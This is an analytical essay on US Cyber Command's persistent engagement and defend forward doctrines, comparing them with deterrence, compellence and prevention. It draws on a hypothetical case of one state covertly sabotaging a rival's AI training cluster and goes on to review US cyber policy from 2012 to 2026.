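# Persistent engagement and defend forward: cyber operations as an alternative to deterrence, and the case of AI sabotage

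## Deterrence, prevention and persistent competition defined

Persistent engagement is the operating concept of United States Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks. Under this concept, the command continuously contests adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting to respond to their attacks. Defend forward, a companion Pentagon policy from 2018, has the command disrupt malicious activity at or near its source, outside US military networks. Both depart from deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Supporters of this shift, including the scholars who developed cyber persistence theory, argue that deterrence is poorly suited to cyberspace. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence because a 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter one another's bids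 for AI dominance by being able to sabotage them.

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. State B is training a large AI system that its rival, state A, fears. Operators working for A have broken into the network that runs B's computing cluster, and every few weeks they corrupt a batch of training data or stall a training run, which then has to restart from an old copy. A says nothing in public, and B's engineers blame faulty hardware at first and only later suspect an intruder.

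Perhaps A had privately warned B against training systems above a certain size, B went ahead, and A is now carrying out its threat. Perhaps A gave no warning because it only wants to delay or ruin the system before it becomes dangerous. Or A and B may carry out such operations against each other all year round, and the AI project is one target among many. The damaged machines would look the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, one has to know what A wants B to do and what would make A stop.

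### What each idea asks of the attacker

The vocabulary comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1966 book *Arms and Influence* treated the power to hurt as bargaining power. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) explains the terms for military readers. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt a rival after it acts. For example, A tells B that it will lose its whole cluster if it starts a training run above a certain size. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so A persuades B that the run would never finish and the money would be wasted. Both require B to know that a threat exists, roughly what would trigger it, and that A can carry it out. Sabotage therefore doesn't deter B if B mistakes it for hardware failure.

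Compellence uses threats or limited force to make a rival stop or undo something. If B's project is already running and A wants it shut down, A is attempting compellence, even if its officials call it deterrence. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a demand to stop needs a deadline, because otherwise B can keep promising to comply later. B also has to give way visibly, whereas a deterred state can pretend it never meant to act. Biddle cites a review of five studies in which the political scientist Alexander Downes put the success rate of compellence at only about 35 percent.

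Deterrence and compellence both leave the decision with B, so A needs to keep some force in reserve. A kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade, and neither does A if it has already wrecked the cluster. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, deterrence has failed by definition once a state has to use force because its target would not comply. That is right about the threat in question, but carrying out one threat may make the next more believable, so a single act of sabotage could mark a failure of deterrence and still strengthen it later.

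A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from gaining a capability that might be dangerous later. It needs no cooperation from B and belongs with what Schelling called brute force, in which the attacker simply takes what it wants. *Striking First*, a study of US policy after the attacks of September 2001, distinguishes it from a preemptive attack, which the striker launches because it believes it is about to be attacked. The study's model of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, whereas Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility was preventive. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence and usually rejects prevention. A's sabotage would count as preemptive only if A believed B was about to attack, which is a much stronger belief than that B's system may one day be dangerous.

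Persistent competition is the interpretation of sabotage as one part of a continuous contest for advantage. A degrades B's project because A benefits for as long as B is slower. A makes no demand and does not intend the sabotage to be decisive. General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, expressed the underlying idea in *An Interview with Paul M. Nakasone* (Eliason, 2019), where he said that using a capability in cyberspace is more powerful than threatening to use it.

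| Reading of A's sabotage | Demand on B | Threat held in reserve | Stopping point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | Do not start, or do not cross a stated line | Essential | A leaves B alone for as long as B holds back |
| Compellence | Stop or undo the project by a deadline | Essential, since B must fear more to come | B complies |
| Preventive attack | None | Unnecessary | The capability is gone, or far enough off |
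| Preemptive attack | None | Unnecessary | The expected attack can no longer happen |
| Persistent competition | None | Unnecessary | None fixed in advance |

Preventive attack and persistent competition can be hard to tell apart in practice. According to *Striking First*, permanently removing a state's nuclear threat will generally require replacing the regime that wanted the weapons. A smaller attack only delays the programme, and since the attack on Osirak, governments have taken care to make even that difficult. If A can only delay B's AI system and still fears the finished product, it will have to attack again. After several attacks, the campaign looks much like persistent competition, even if A's leaders still think of it as prevention. One test for distinguishing the two is whether A would leave B's networks alone once the AI project was gone.

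### When restraint pays

A little arithmetic shows what deterrence needs from A besides the ability to do harm. Let G be B's gain from going ahead and C the cost to B of an attack. Let p be the chance that A attacks if B goes ahead, and q the chance that A attacks even if B holds back. Going ahead is then worth G − p × C to B, and holding back is worth −q × C. Restraint pays when holding back is worth more, which rearranges to:

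G < (p − q) × C

Suppose, using invented figures, that G = 20, C = 100 and p = 0.5. If A never attacks a B that holds back, q is 0 and the right-hand side is 50, which exceeds 20, so the threat deters B. But suppose A's operators are in B's networks most of the time, whether or not B holds back, and q is 0.4. The right-hand side then falls to 10, below 20, and B does better by going ahead.

Going ahead is worth −30 to B in both situations, but the value of restraint falls from 0 to −40 when A's attacks continue regardless of what B does. B then no longer has a reason to hold back.

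With these figures, the threat stops working once q reaches 0.3. A could threaten something worse, but at q = 0.4, C would have to exceed 200, and if p and q are equal, no value of C would be large enough. Denial lowers G instead. If B came to think that sabotage would probably spoil the system, G might fall from 20 to 8, and B would do better to hold back even at q = 0.4. B would then be holding back because the project seemed unlikely to succeed, rather than out of fear of what A would do next.

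The condition simplifies in at least two ways. First, it assumes that an attack harms B equally whether or not B has held back. If A does minor harm when B holds back and serious harm when B doesn't, deterrence can work even when q is high. Second, p and q are B's beliefs, which may be badly wrong if A works in secret.

Some accounts of deterrence leave out q. *The Concept of Deterrence and Its Applicability in the Cyber Domain* (Fischer, 2019) compares the value and probability of a gain with those of a loss, which tacitly assumes that a state suffers nothing if it holds back. Military planners had already addressed this gap in U.S. Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006). There, an adversary weighs the benefits of acting, the costs of acting and the "consequences of restraint", and commanders must convince it that restraint will bring an acceptable outcome.

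Historical cases suggest that the omission matters. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book about coercion over nuclear programmes, argues that even severe and believable threats fail if the target expects to be punished whether or not it complies. Its most striking example is Iraq, which destroyed its unconventional weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Over the decade, Iraq's leaders concluded that compliance would never end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. South Africa's leaders reasoned similarly in the 1970s and 1980s that conceding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions as long as apartheid continued.

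Iran in 2003 is a partial exception. After the US invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its weapons work even though no one had tried to reassure it, but it moved other work underground. A large enough C can apparently have some effect even when q is well above zero.

These were mostly open disputes with stated demands. Secret sabotage probably makes reassurance harder, because A cannot easily show that it has stopped doing something it never admitted to. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* attributes the credibility of such promises to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint, and a state that routinely sabotages its rivals has little of that reputation. A also does not fully control q. If a third state is also breaking into B's cluster, B may expect more intrusions whatever A promises.

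### Espionage, disruption and sabotage

B's estimate of q also depends on how it interprets the intruders it finds. Cyber espionage copies information and leaves the system working, as when A reads B's training code. Disruption interrupts a service for a time, as when A knocks the cluster offline for a day. Sabotage damages the system or what it produces, sometimes without the owner noticing, as when A alters the data so that B's model comes out worse. Nakasone gave Eliason real cases that roughly fit these categories. Foreign services spent years stealing secrets from US networks. In 2012 and 2013 Iran flooded the networks of New York financial firms with traffic. In 2014 Iran deleted data at an American casino, and North Korea attacked Sony Pictures, leaving thousands of computers inoperable. The categories are harder to tell apart before an attack than after it, because a spy and a saboteur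 need much the same access. Presidential Policy Directive 20, the secret order of October 2012 entitled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, put intelligence gathering and operations with "cyber effects" under separate rules, yet its definition of gathering included information for use in future operations. An engineer in B who finds A's software on a server may be unable to tell whether A put it there to read files or to ruin them. Spying alone could therefore persuade B that attacks will come whatever B does.

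### US policy before 2018

The same directive governed American cyber operations until 2018. Agencies were generally supposed to reserve defensive operations outside government networks for threats that network defence and law enforcement could not handle in time. Any operation likely to cause loss of life, serious economic harm or similar consequences needed the president's specific approval. In *The DoD Cyber Strategy* (2015), the Department of Defense promised to operate under a "doctrine of restraint" and to exhaust network defence and law enforcement first. It expected to deter attacks by threatening a response, improving defences and making networks resilient enough to keep working under attack. The response could come well after the event and outside cyberspace, as when the Justice Department indicted five members of China's People's Liberation Army for stealing US intellectual property.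 In December 2015, the Obama administration sent Congress a deterrence policy, after Congress had long complained that none existed. According to Nextgov's *White House sends cyber deterrence policy to Congress* (2015), the policy concentrated on serious threats such as attacks meant to cause casualties or disrupt the power grid.

The United States had the means to act despite its restraint. The 2012 directive also told agencies to identify targets of national importance and maintain offensive capabilities against them, and the Pentagon was building a force of 133 cyber teams with nearly 6,200 people. One would expect a state that wants to keep a threat in reserve to have a large force and seldom use it.

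It is harder to tell whether the policy worked than its critics acknowledged. Nakasone told Eliason that US responses to intrusions "have not worked", and pointed to the progression from theft to destruction. *More Aggressive and Less Ambitious* (Rovner 2020) likewise describes US cyber forces as holding back despite repeated attacks. But Nakasone was defending a new approach, and a list of attacks that happened cannot show how many others the threat of retaliation prevented. The State Department, in its recommendations on deterrence, hoped for a "continued absence" of cyber attacks serious enough to count as a use of force, which implies that there had been none. Deterrence may explain that absence, but it is also possible that nobody had wanted to launch such an attack.

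President Trump scrapped the directive in August 2018. Mitchell (2018), in *Mixed views as Trump scraps Obama order on offensive cyber actions*, found that the decision worried Obama administration veterans and some people in industry, while others said the old approval process had been undermining deterrence. Cyber Command was already moving to different language, and a few months later Nakasone (2019) described its change from a "response force" to a "persistence force".

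## How US Cyber Command carries out the doctrine

### The two documents of 2018

Cyber Command introduced persistent engagement in the spring of 2018 in a short Command Vision, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*. The document argued that rivals were gaining ground through operations too small to start a war, and that a force which waited for each intrusion would always arrive late. It called for the command to take and keep the initiative by engaging adversaries continuously and making them uncertain wherever they operated. Over time, it predicted, adversaries would have to spend more on defence and would attack less. It also acknowledged the risks that concentrating a small force on the most capable states would leave less attention for everyone else, and that rivals would accuse the United States of militarising cyberspace.

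In September 2018 the Pentagon published a summary of its new Cyber Strategy, which made defending forward the policy of the whole department, even against hostile activity that fell short of armed conflict. US forces would also gather intelligence and prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis or a war. In the White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018), published the same month, President Trump used the older language of deterrence, promising to "deter and, if necessary, punish" people who used cyber tools for malicious purposes.

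Persistent engagement is how U.S. Cyber Command carries out the policy of defend forward. According to *CYBER 101* (2022), the command's public explainer, the Pentagon has decided to defend forward, Cyber Command has the main responsibility for doing so, and persistent engagement is the "operational framework" for its daily work. The history is less orderly than this account suggests, because the Command Vision came out months before the Pentagon's strategy and already discussed defending forward.

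The two ideas also differ slightly in scope. Defending forward is about where the military operates, whereas persistent engagement is about operating continuously and includes the daily work of securing the military's own systems. Patching a Pentagon server, for example, is part of persistent engagement but not of defending forward. Forward operations can take place on an enemy's computers, on the networks of an ally's ministry, or on a rented server in a country uninvolved in the conflict.

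### Who may order an operation

A continuous campaign needs quick approval, which the 2012 directive had made hard to get. In August 2018 Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. As far as outsiders can tell, the president can approve a kind of mission in advance, within limits, and let the Pentagon decide when to carry it out. This is faster, but it gives the State Department and the intelligence agencies fewer chances to object before an operation. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022 and, according to press reports at the time, left most of the delegation in place.

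Congress removed another obstacle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which Trump signed the same August. American law requires the president to sign a written finding before an agency takes covert action, meaning an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the US role. Traditional military activities are exempt. Government lawyers had long disagreed about whether secret cyber operations far from any battlefield were exempt too, and Congress decided in section 1632 that they were. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, still traces the department's posture to that change (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

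Section 1642 of the same act lets the president and the secretary of defense order Cyber Command to act in foreign networks if Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is waging an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people. The action must be proportional and meant to "disrupt, defeat, and deter" the attacks. Attempts to influence American elections count as attacks. An earlier act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's armed services committees about a sensitive cyber operation within 48 hours.

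All of this is American law, which doesn't determine whether an operation respects another country's sovereignty. It also covers only foreign networks, a gap that intruders exploit. The command's current head, Rudd (2026), told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that foreign adversaries frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. In those cases Cyber Command has to share what it knows with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect domestic networks.

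### Hunting by invitation

A hunt forward operation starts when a foreign government invites a US team to search its networks for intruders. The two sides must agree on which networks the team may enter, such as those of a foreign ministry or an electricity company. Members of the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of Cyber Command that defends the United States against foreign hackers, then sit beside the host's staff and look for malicious activity and weaknesses. Much of this work involves comparing what machines are doing with what they should be doing. For example, the team might investigate an administrator's account that logs in at three in the morning or a mail server that sends large files to an unfamiliar address.

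The host learns where the intruders are and how they got in. The Americans take home copies of the intruders' tools and knowledge of their methods, which the intruders may also use against US networks. Rudd counted more than a hundred deployments to over 30 countries in recent years, including more than two dozen missions in 2025, so many hosts have presumably invited the teams back.

The need for an invitation is also the main weakness of these operations. Cyber Command can search only where a government lets it, and some of the governments most reluctant to let Americans in may have the worst infections. If a hunt finds nothing, the network may be clean or the intruder may be well hidden. An intruder who notices the search can delete the evidence and come back later. After the team leaves, the host has to do the repairs, which may mean rebuilding large systems with few trained people.

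U.S. Cyber Command describes the hunts as strictly defensive, which seems a fair description of what the teams do on the host's machines. But the host is still letting a foreign military look through its networks, and what the team learns there about a Russian or Chinese group would be just as useful to colleagues planning to disrupt that group elsewhere.

### Publishing an adversary's malware

Since November 2018 the Cyber National Mission Force has posted some of the foreign malware it finds in hunts and other operations on VirusTotal, a website where security companies and researchers compare suspicious files. Before releasing a sample, analysts have to consider whether publication would reveal how they got it or end a useful opportunity to watch the intruders using it. Once a sample is posted, security companies analyze it and write rules to detect it, which their customers receive in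 routine updates. These updates block the malware even on networks where Cyber Command has never operated.

Publishing malware takes the least effort of all the operations and is the least provocative, since nobody has to break into anything and no foreign government has grounds to complain about its territory. One file can protect a very large number of machines, but it can also be nearly worthless. An attacker may be able to evade a detection rule by altering the code slightly, and many machines, particularly in factories and utilities, rarely receive updates. Intruders also learn from the publication that they have been detected, and criminals get a sample to study.

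Rudd told the Senate that such releases make internet users safer and frustrate the military and intelligence operations of authoritarian regimes, but he gave no figures for either effect. If a release stops a tool from working, the next intrusion is less likely to succeed, whether or not the intruder is afraid. This resembles deterrence by denial, although the command would count the operation a success even if the intruder kept trying just as hard and achieved less.

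### Disrupting an adversary's infrastructure

Cyber Command also disrupts adversaries' systems, as it reportedly did with TrickBot. TrickBot was a network of hijacked computers, more than a million over the years, that criminals used to steal banking details and install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each hijacked computer regularly contacted a control server and downloaded a file of new instructions, including which servers to contact next. In late September 2020 somebody sent out a file that gave the server address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Computers that accepted the file tried to connect to themselves and lost contact with the criminals. *The Washington Post* reported in October that Cyber Command was responsible and was trying to protect the coming presidential election.

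Before such an operation, operators must learn where the target's servers are, how infected machines verify instructions, and what else runs on the same equipment. Much of that knowledge comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, which Rudd also directs. Rudd named Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act as a primary source of intelligence for countering threats such as ransomware. Section 702 allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies.

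The target immediately loses time, because its staff have to work out what went wrong, rent new servers and reconnect whatever they can. They may also start to suspect one another. A well-organised group will have spare servers ready, so the loss may be small. The operation also usually reveals the access that made it possible, so the attacker may not be able to use it again. If the NSA was secretly reading the same server, it loses a source, and the government has to decide beforehand whether a few weeks of disruption are worth that loss. The operation can also harm bystanders, because a rented server may host the website of an unrelated business.

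### Holding access for later

Sometimes operators break into a network, such as that of an air-defence system or a power company, without disrupting it. They learn how it works, leave a hidden tool or keep a stolen password, and return now and then to check that they can still get in. This gives a commander the option of switching something off in a crisis, which is what the Pentagon had in mind in 2018 when it called for capabilities prepared in advance.

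Governments say little about such access when it is their own. *The New York Times* reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's electric grid, and Trump denied it. American officials speak much more openly about China's use of much the same technique. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026) told the House that China places disruptive capabilities inside sensitive US infrastructure in advance. She took this as preparation for a possible conflict in which China would want to disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. She said that two Chinese state-sponsored groups, one of them Volt Typhoon, persist even after defenders discover them.

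The American raid in January 2026 that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, may have used prepared access, but outsiders can't say how much the cyber operation contributed. Rudd praised his personnel for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, and Trump credited a cyberattack for the power cuts that accompanied it. But Otto reports that experts thought the visible physical attacks could plausibly explain the cuts on their own.

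Access can also be lost. The owner may undo months of work by replacing a router, updating software or changing a password, and the attacker may not find out until it needs the access. Testing the access properly would mean causing the damage. Of everything the command does, holding this access comes closest to the old idea of a force kept in reserve, but it is awkward to use as a deterrent because a rival that knows enough to fear it may also know enough to remove it.

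### Servers in other people's countries

In *CYBER 101*, U.S. Cyber Command compares its work to the Navy sailing the seas and the Air Force patrolling the skies. The comparison is imperfect because nobody owns the high seas, while every server has an owner and sits in some country, often a friendly one. Hackers often rent servers in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands, where connections are fast and traffic looks legitimate. Disrupting an attack "at its source" may therefore mean interfering with a computer in an allied country's data centre.

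Operations on servers in other countries had already caused trouble before 2018. In 2016 Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's online propaganda, some of which was hosted on commercial servers in Europe and elsewhere. *The Washington Post* later reported a fierce argument inside the government about whether to tell the host countries first. Officials at the CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to give notice, while Pentagon leaders thought it unnecessary and worried about losing surprise.

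Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, expected more of this under the new doctrine. In *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (2019), he warned that the command's efforts to cause friction for adversaries could also cause friction with allies. Allied governments might lose trust in the United States if it acted on their territory without asking. They might also lose intelligence if the Americans knocked out a server that their own services were secretly monitoring. Adversaries could deliberately route their operations through countries where an American intrusion would cause the most offence. Smeets suggested that the United States agree with its allies in advance on when and how it may act in their networks.

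Cyber Command has publicly answered such worries by stressing partnership, and above all invitation. Its teams hunt on foreign networks because the host has asked them to, and they share their findings with the host. This is convincing for hunting, and the number of missions suggests that many governments are comfortable with the arrangement. But it doesn't answer Smeets's objection, which was mainly about disruption. An ally's invitation to search its foreign ministry's networks does not give Americans permission to wipe a rented server in Frankfurt, and if Cyber Command asked for permission each time, it would lose much of the speed that NSPM-13 was supposed to provide.

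Allies may mind less than Smeets feared. In *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Royal United Services Institute, Louise Marie Hurel notes that European and other states have publicly shown renewed interest in offensive capabilities of their own. Governments that want to conduct such operations themselves may be slower to complain about them. They will also be operating on the same rented servers, so allies' operations could interfere with each other more often.

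### From the 2023 strategies to the war-fighting emphasis of 2026

The doctrine continued after the presidency changed parties. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 promised to use all the instruments of national power to disrupt hostile hackers, and the Pentagon's cyber strategy of that year kept defend forward by name. Experience in the intervening years had also led the Pentagon to conclude that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation have little deterrent effect on their own. It wanted to combine them with other military and diplomatic tools, and to keep up steady operations below the level of war.

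The second Trump administration published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) on 6 March 2026. It runs to about five pages under six headings, and the first, "Shape Adversary Behavior", contains most of what concerns Cyber Command. It calls for the government to use its full range of defensive and offensive operations, and to "detect, confront, and defeat" adversaries before they get into American networks. Details are scarce. The White House's announcement (2026) left action and resources to later policy documents, and *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that much of the implementation plan is classified.

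James Lewis, one of the experts RUSI asked for comment, sees the priority on striking adversaries before they can act as a major departure. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber strategy whom RUSI also asked, sees it as a continuation of the turn that began in 2018 and ran through the Biden years. Lonergan has the better case on the kind of operation involved, because the 2018 Command Vision already aimed to stop attacks before they reached American defences. Lewis calls such action "pre-emptive", but much of it would be preventive, since the strategy does not require an attack to be imminent.

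Cyber operations have become more closely tied to conventional warfare. In the strategy, the White House cites three successes: breaking up online scammers and seizing $15 billion from them, supporting the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and blinding Venezuela's defences during the capture of Maduro. The last two supported conventional military attacks. According to Otto, Sutton described the same shift in September 2026, saying that cyber had become more than a "cyber-on-cyber tool" for countering hackers and was now an integrated part of warfare. The original doctrine focused on the daily contest with other hackers, which now has to compete for people with commanders who want cyber operations to disable enemy defences such as radar.

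There are not enough people for both. Sutton said at the same event that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply". Rudd had told the Senate in April that his forces met readiness standards but were too few for the threat, and that when the Pentagon set up the command and its teams, it had not fully foreseen what sustaining operations at scale would take. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short* warns that the command may be unable to support a war and speed up its separate campaigns against hackers at the same time. A reorganisation called CYBERCOM 2.0, which the secretary of defense approved in late 2025, is supposed to help by recruiting, training and keeping more specialised operators, but this will take years.

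The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was meant to explain its priorities in its own cyber strategy, the first since 2023. In early September 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* cited three people familiar with the plan, two of whom said the date could change. No release had been reported by early December. The department may have finished a classified version, as it did in 2023, when it released a public summary some months later.

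Sutton has previewed the strategy's likely content. In her April testimony, she said it would aim for the most "capable, lethal, and agile cyber force in the world". She listed three priorities for her office, which were to integrate cyber operations with all other military operations, to gain an advantage in cyberspace, and to reorganise the force. The Record reported that in another preview for lawmakers, she described that advantage as "below the level of armed conflict" and promised to deny adversaries freedom of movement. The second priority reflects persistent engagement, but persistent engagement is no longer the organising idea of the whole strategy.

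### Private firms join the offensive

Companies have been part of the doctrine from the start, using published malware to write security updates. More than a hundred also exchange information with Cyber Command through a voluntary programme called UNDERADVISEMENT, which according to Rudd has helped network owners find and remove intruders. But American law has generally forbidden companies to break into other people's computers, even to pursue a thief. Members of Congress introduced bills to loosen this rule in 2019 and 2025, but neither passed. The 2025 bill would have revived letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers.

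The White House promised in its March strategy to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks. The order Trump signed on 12 August 2026, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), sets out what this means. It creates a federal programme in which vetted American companies can carry out surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups, under government control. One director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security will run the programme, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Detailed procedures were due within 60 days, according to the law firm Hunton's *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Government-Directed Private Sector Cyber Operations*.

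The order is narrower than the strategy. *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the order creates no new legal authorities and that firms may act against criminals but not against states. That restriction is sensible but hard to apply. The law firm Steptoe asks in *Private Sector Hackers* what happens when politicians protect and profit from the criminals, as US authorities say some do with the scam centres of Southeast Asia. At some point such a gang becomes an arm of the state, and a US firm that attacks it is attacking a foreign government. Steptoe also worries that firms will improve their tools in these operations and that the tools or the skills will spread.

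It is unclear how many firms will want the work. Lewis recalls, in the RUSI collection, that the Justice Department found a way to approve private counter-hacking under President Obama, but companies were afraid to use it. Government supervision may reassure some of their lawyers this time. If the programme does attract capable firms, it could take over some of Cyber Command's work on ransomware gangs and free its teams to focus on China and Russia. But a company that takes down a criminal's server may also destroy access that a military team took a year to gain. Defense One notes that the departments involved have yet to show how they will avoid interfering with one another.

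### Coercion and taking advantage in the official wording

Lonergan argues in the RUSI collection that the 2026 strategy also repeats an old confusion between coercion and the use of force. The heading "Shape Adversary Behavior" and the promise of consequences for attackers imply coercion, and even compellence, since the United States apparently wants its rivals to change what they are already doing. But to "detect, confront, and defeat" them is to use force against them. She likens this to a fait accompli, in which a state takes something without first making a demand or a threat. Advocates of persistent engagement think cyber operations work this way.

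The text supports her, with one complication. The White House pledges in a single sentence to "erode" adversaries' capabilities and to "raise the costs" of their aggression. A cost can be a punishment that a rival is supposed to fear, or an ordinary expense, such as the price of new servers, that slows a rival down even without a threat. Rudd uses "expensive" in the second sense when he says that cooperation with industry makes adversaries' campaigns more expensive for them and less consequential for the United States. So some of the language about costs may be less coercive than it sounds.

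Other passages are threats on any reading. Adversaries are "on notice", and the government will "impose consequences on those who do act against us". But the strategy lacks the other half of a coercive bargain, because it sets no line that a rival must not cross and does not suggest that a rival who stops hacking will be left in peace. It does not name China or Russia, and it mentions Iran and Maduro only as past targets. The promise to strike adversaries before they get in may even lead a state to expect attacks when it is holding back, which would give it less reason to hold back. The word "deter" occurs only once, in a sentence about using AI to protect federal networks, where it means something close to denial.

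US policy combined deterrence with direct disruption long before 2026. Congress put "disrupt, defeat, and deter" side by side in the 2018 act. In *CYBER 101*, U.S. Cyber Command first warns that anyone who threatens American networks can expect consequences "in response", which is deterrence by punishment. A few paragraphs later, it says that its approach stops adversaries from launching attacks in the first place. The command's operators have also done both. Before the 2018 congressional elections, *The New York Times* reported, they sent messages to individual Russian operatives warning them that the United States had identified them. Around election day, according to *The Washington Post*, they cut the internet connection of a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns, which did not depend on the Russians deciding to stop.

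A charitable reader could reconcile the two by separating war from hostile activity short of war. On this view, Cyber Command contests hackers every day because threats won't stop them, while its ability to help win a war helps deter one. Rudd's testimony fits this quite well. He describes the hunts as part of defending the homeland, and his section on "Enabling Deterrence" is largely about the help his command gives to the regional commands that would fight China, North Korea or Russia. Sutton also speaks of deterring war. But she wants to signal American resolve to contest aggression in cyberspace itself too, and her complaint that China's hackers are "undeterred" suggests she hasn't given up on deterring them.

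## Why some scholars say deterrence does not fit cyberspace

The scholars behind persistent engagement think that nobody can deter hackers, at least from routine spying, stealing and probing. Sutton's description of China's hackers as "undeterred" assumes that somebody could. Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, made the case against deterrence in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). They later developed it into a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), with Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command. Harknett was scholar in residence at the command until the end of 2016 and was still advising it in 2017, the year before it announced persistent engagement, so the theory and the doctrine developed together.

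### From connected networks to the initiative

Their argument has five steps.

1. Networks are interconnected, so contact is constant. A state that joins the internet connects itself to everyone else on it, including its enemies, and stays connected for as long as it wants the benefits.
2. Vulnerabilities are plentiful and keep changing. It is hard to crash the internet as a whole, but it contains billions of devices with flaws, and each new version of a program can close some holes and open others. Intruders can exploit the parts without much fear of breaking the whole, which they use too.
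3. Each exploitation is small, but the gains add up. One stolen file rarely matters, whereas thousands of thefts over a decade may shift wealth or military power from one state to another.
4. States therefore gain by taking. A state that can quietly get what it wants, without starting a war, has little need to threaten anyone.
5. Security therefore lies in keeping the initiative. A state has to find and fix its own weaknesses before others use them, and to exploit its rivals' weaknesses before they fix them.

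Fischerkeller argued in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that deterrence tries to avoid contact by threatening force, while connected networks make contact inevitable. The later book *Cyber Persistence Theory* makes the stronger claim that the structure of the network puts every connected state under pressure to act, whatever its leaders would prefer. Ward (2023), in a review with the same title, quotes the book's term for this pressure, a "structural imperative to persist".

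In the deterrence calculation, q is the chance of suffering an attack while holding back. These scholars claim that q is always high in cyberspace, so threats have little effect.

Keeping the initiative covers more than hacking. *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2020) gives the example of the NSA telling Microsoft about a serious flaw it had found in Windows 10, so that Microsoft could release a fix in January 2020 before attackers widely knew of the flaw. *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) even includes the State Department's 2020 campaign to stop China's candidate from becoming head of the UN's intellectual property agency. These are sensible things for a government to do, but if the concept is broad enough to include winning a diplomatic vote, it is hard to think of a useful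 policy it would exclude.

### The cyber fait accompli

North Korea is the clearest case of a state gaining by taking. When the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on the country in 2016, its hackers responded by making banks transfer money to them, robbing cryptocurrency exchanges and laundering the proceeds. A UN panel estimated in August 2019 that they had raised about $2 billion for the country's weapons programmes. According to Fischerkeller and Harknett, that was more than three times what North Korea had made from counterfeiting currency in the previous four decades.

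North Korea demanded nothing from the banks it robbed and did not use the threat of more thefts to coerce them. Unlike a coercer, a thief would rather go unnoticed. The thefts reduced the harm from sanctions, which were themselves an attempt at coercion, without North Korea having to persuade anyone to lift them.

In *Policy Roundtable*, Chesney, Smeets and colleagues debated how to classify such behaviour. Fischerkeller and Harknett's contribution defines a cyber fait accompli as a limited gain that a state takes unilaterally at a target's expense, and keeps because the target does not notice the loss, cannot respond or chooses not to. Another of Fischerkeller's examples is China's theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Such gains can take a long time. In 2013, the security company Mandiant found that Chinese hackers who stole intellectual property kept access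 to a victim's network for an average of 356 days.

The idea of the fait accompli comes from the study of territorial disputes, where the standard recent example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The political scientist Dan Altman found that states which grab territory look for gaps in the other side's red lines and take something the other side would rather lose than fight over. Clearer red lines should therefore help prevent such seizures. In cyberspace, Fischerkeller argues, the gaps are in the software, and no threat will close them. A threat can also fail in several ways, whereas he thinks an attempted fait accompli fails only if the defender anticipates it and acts first.

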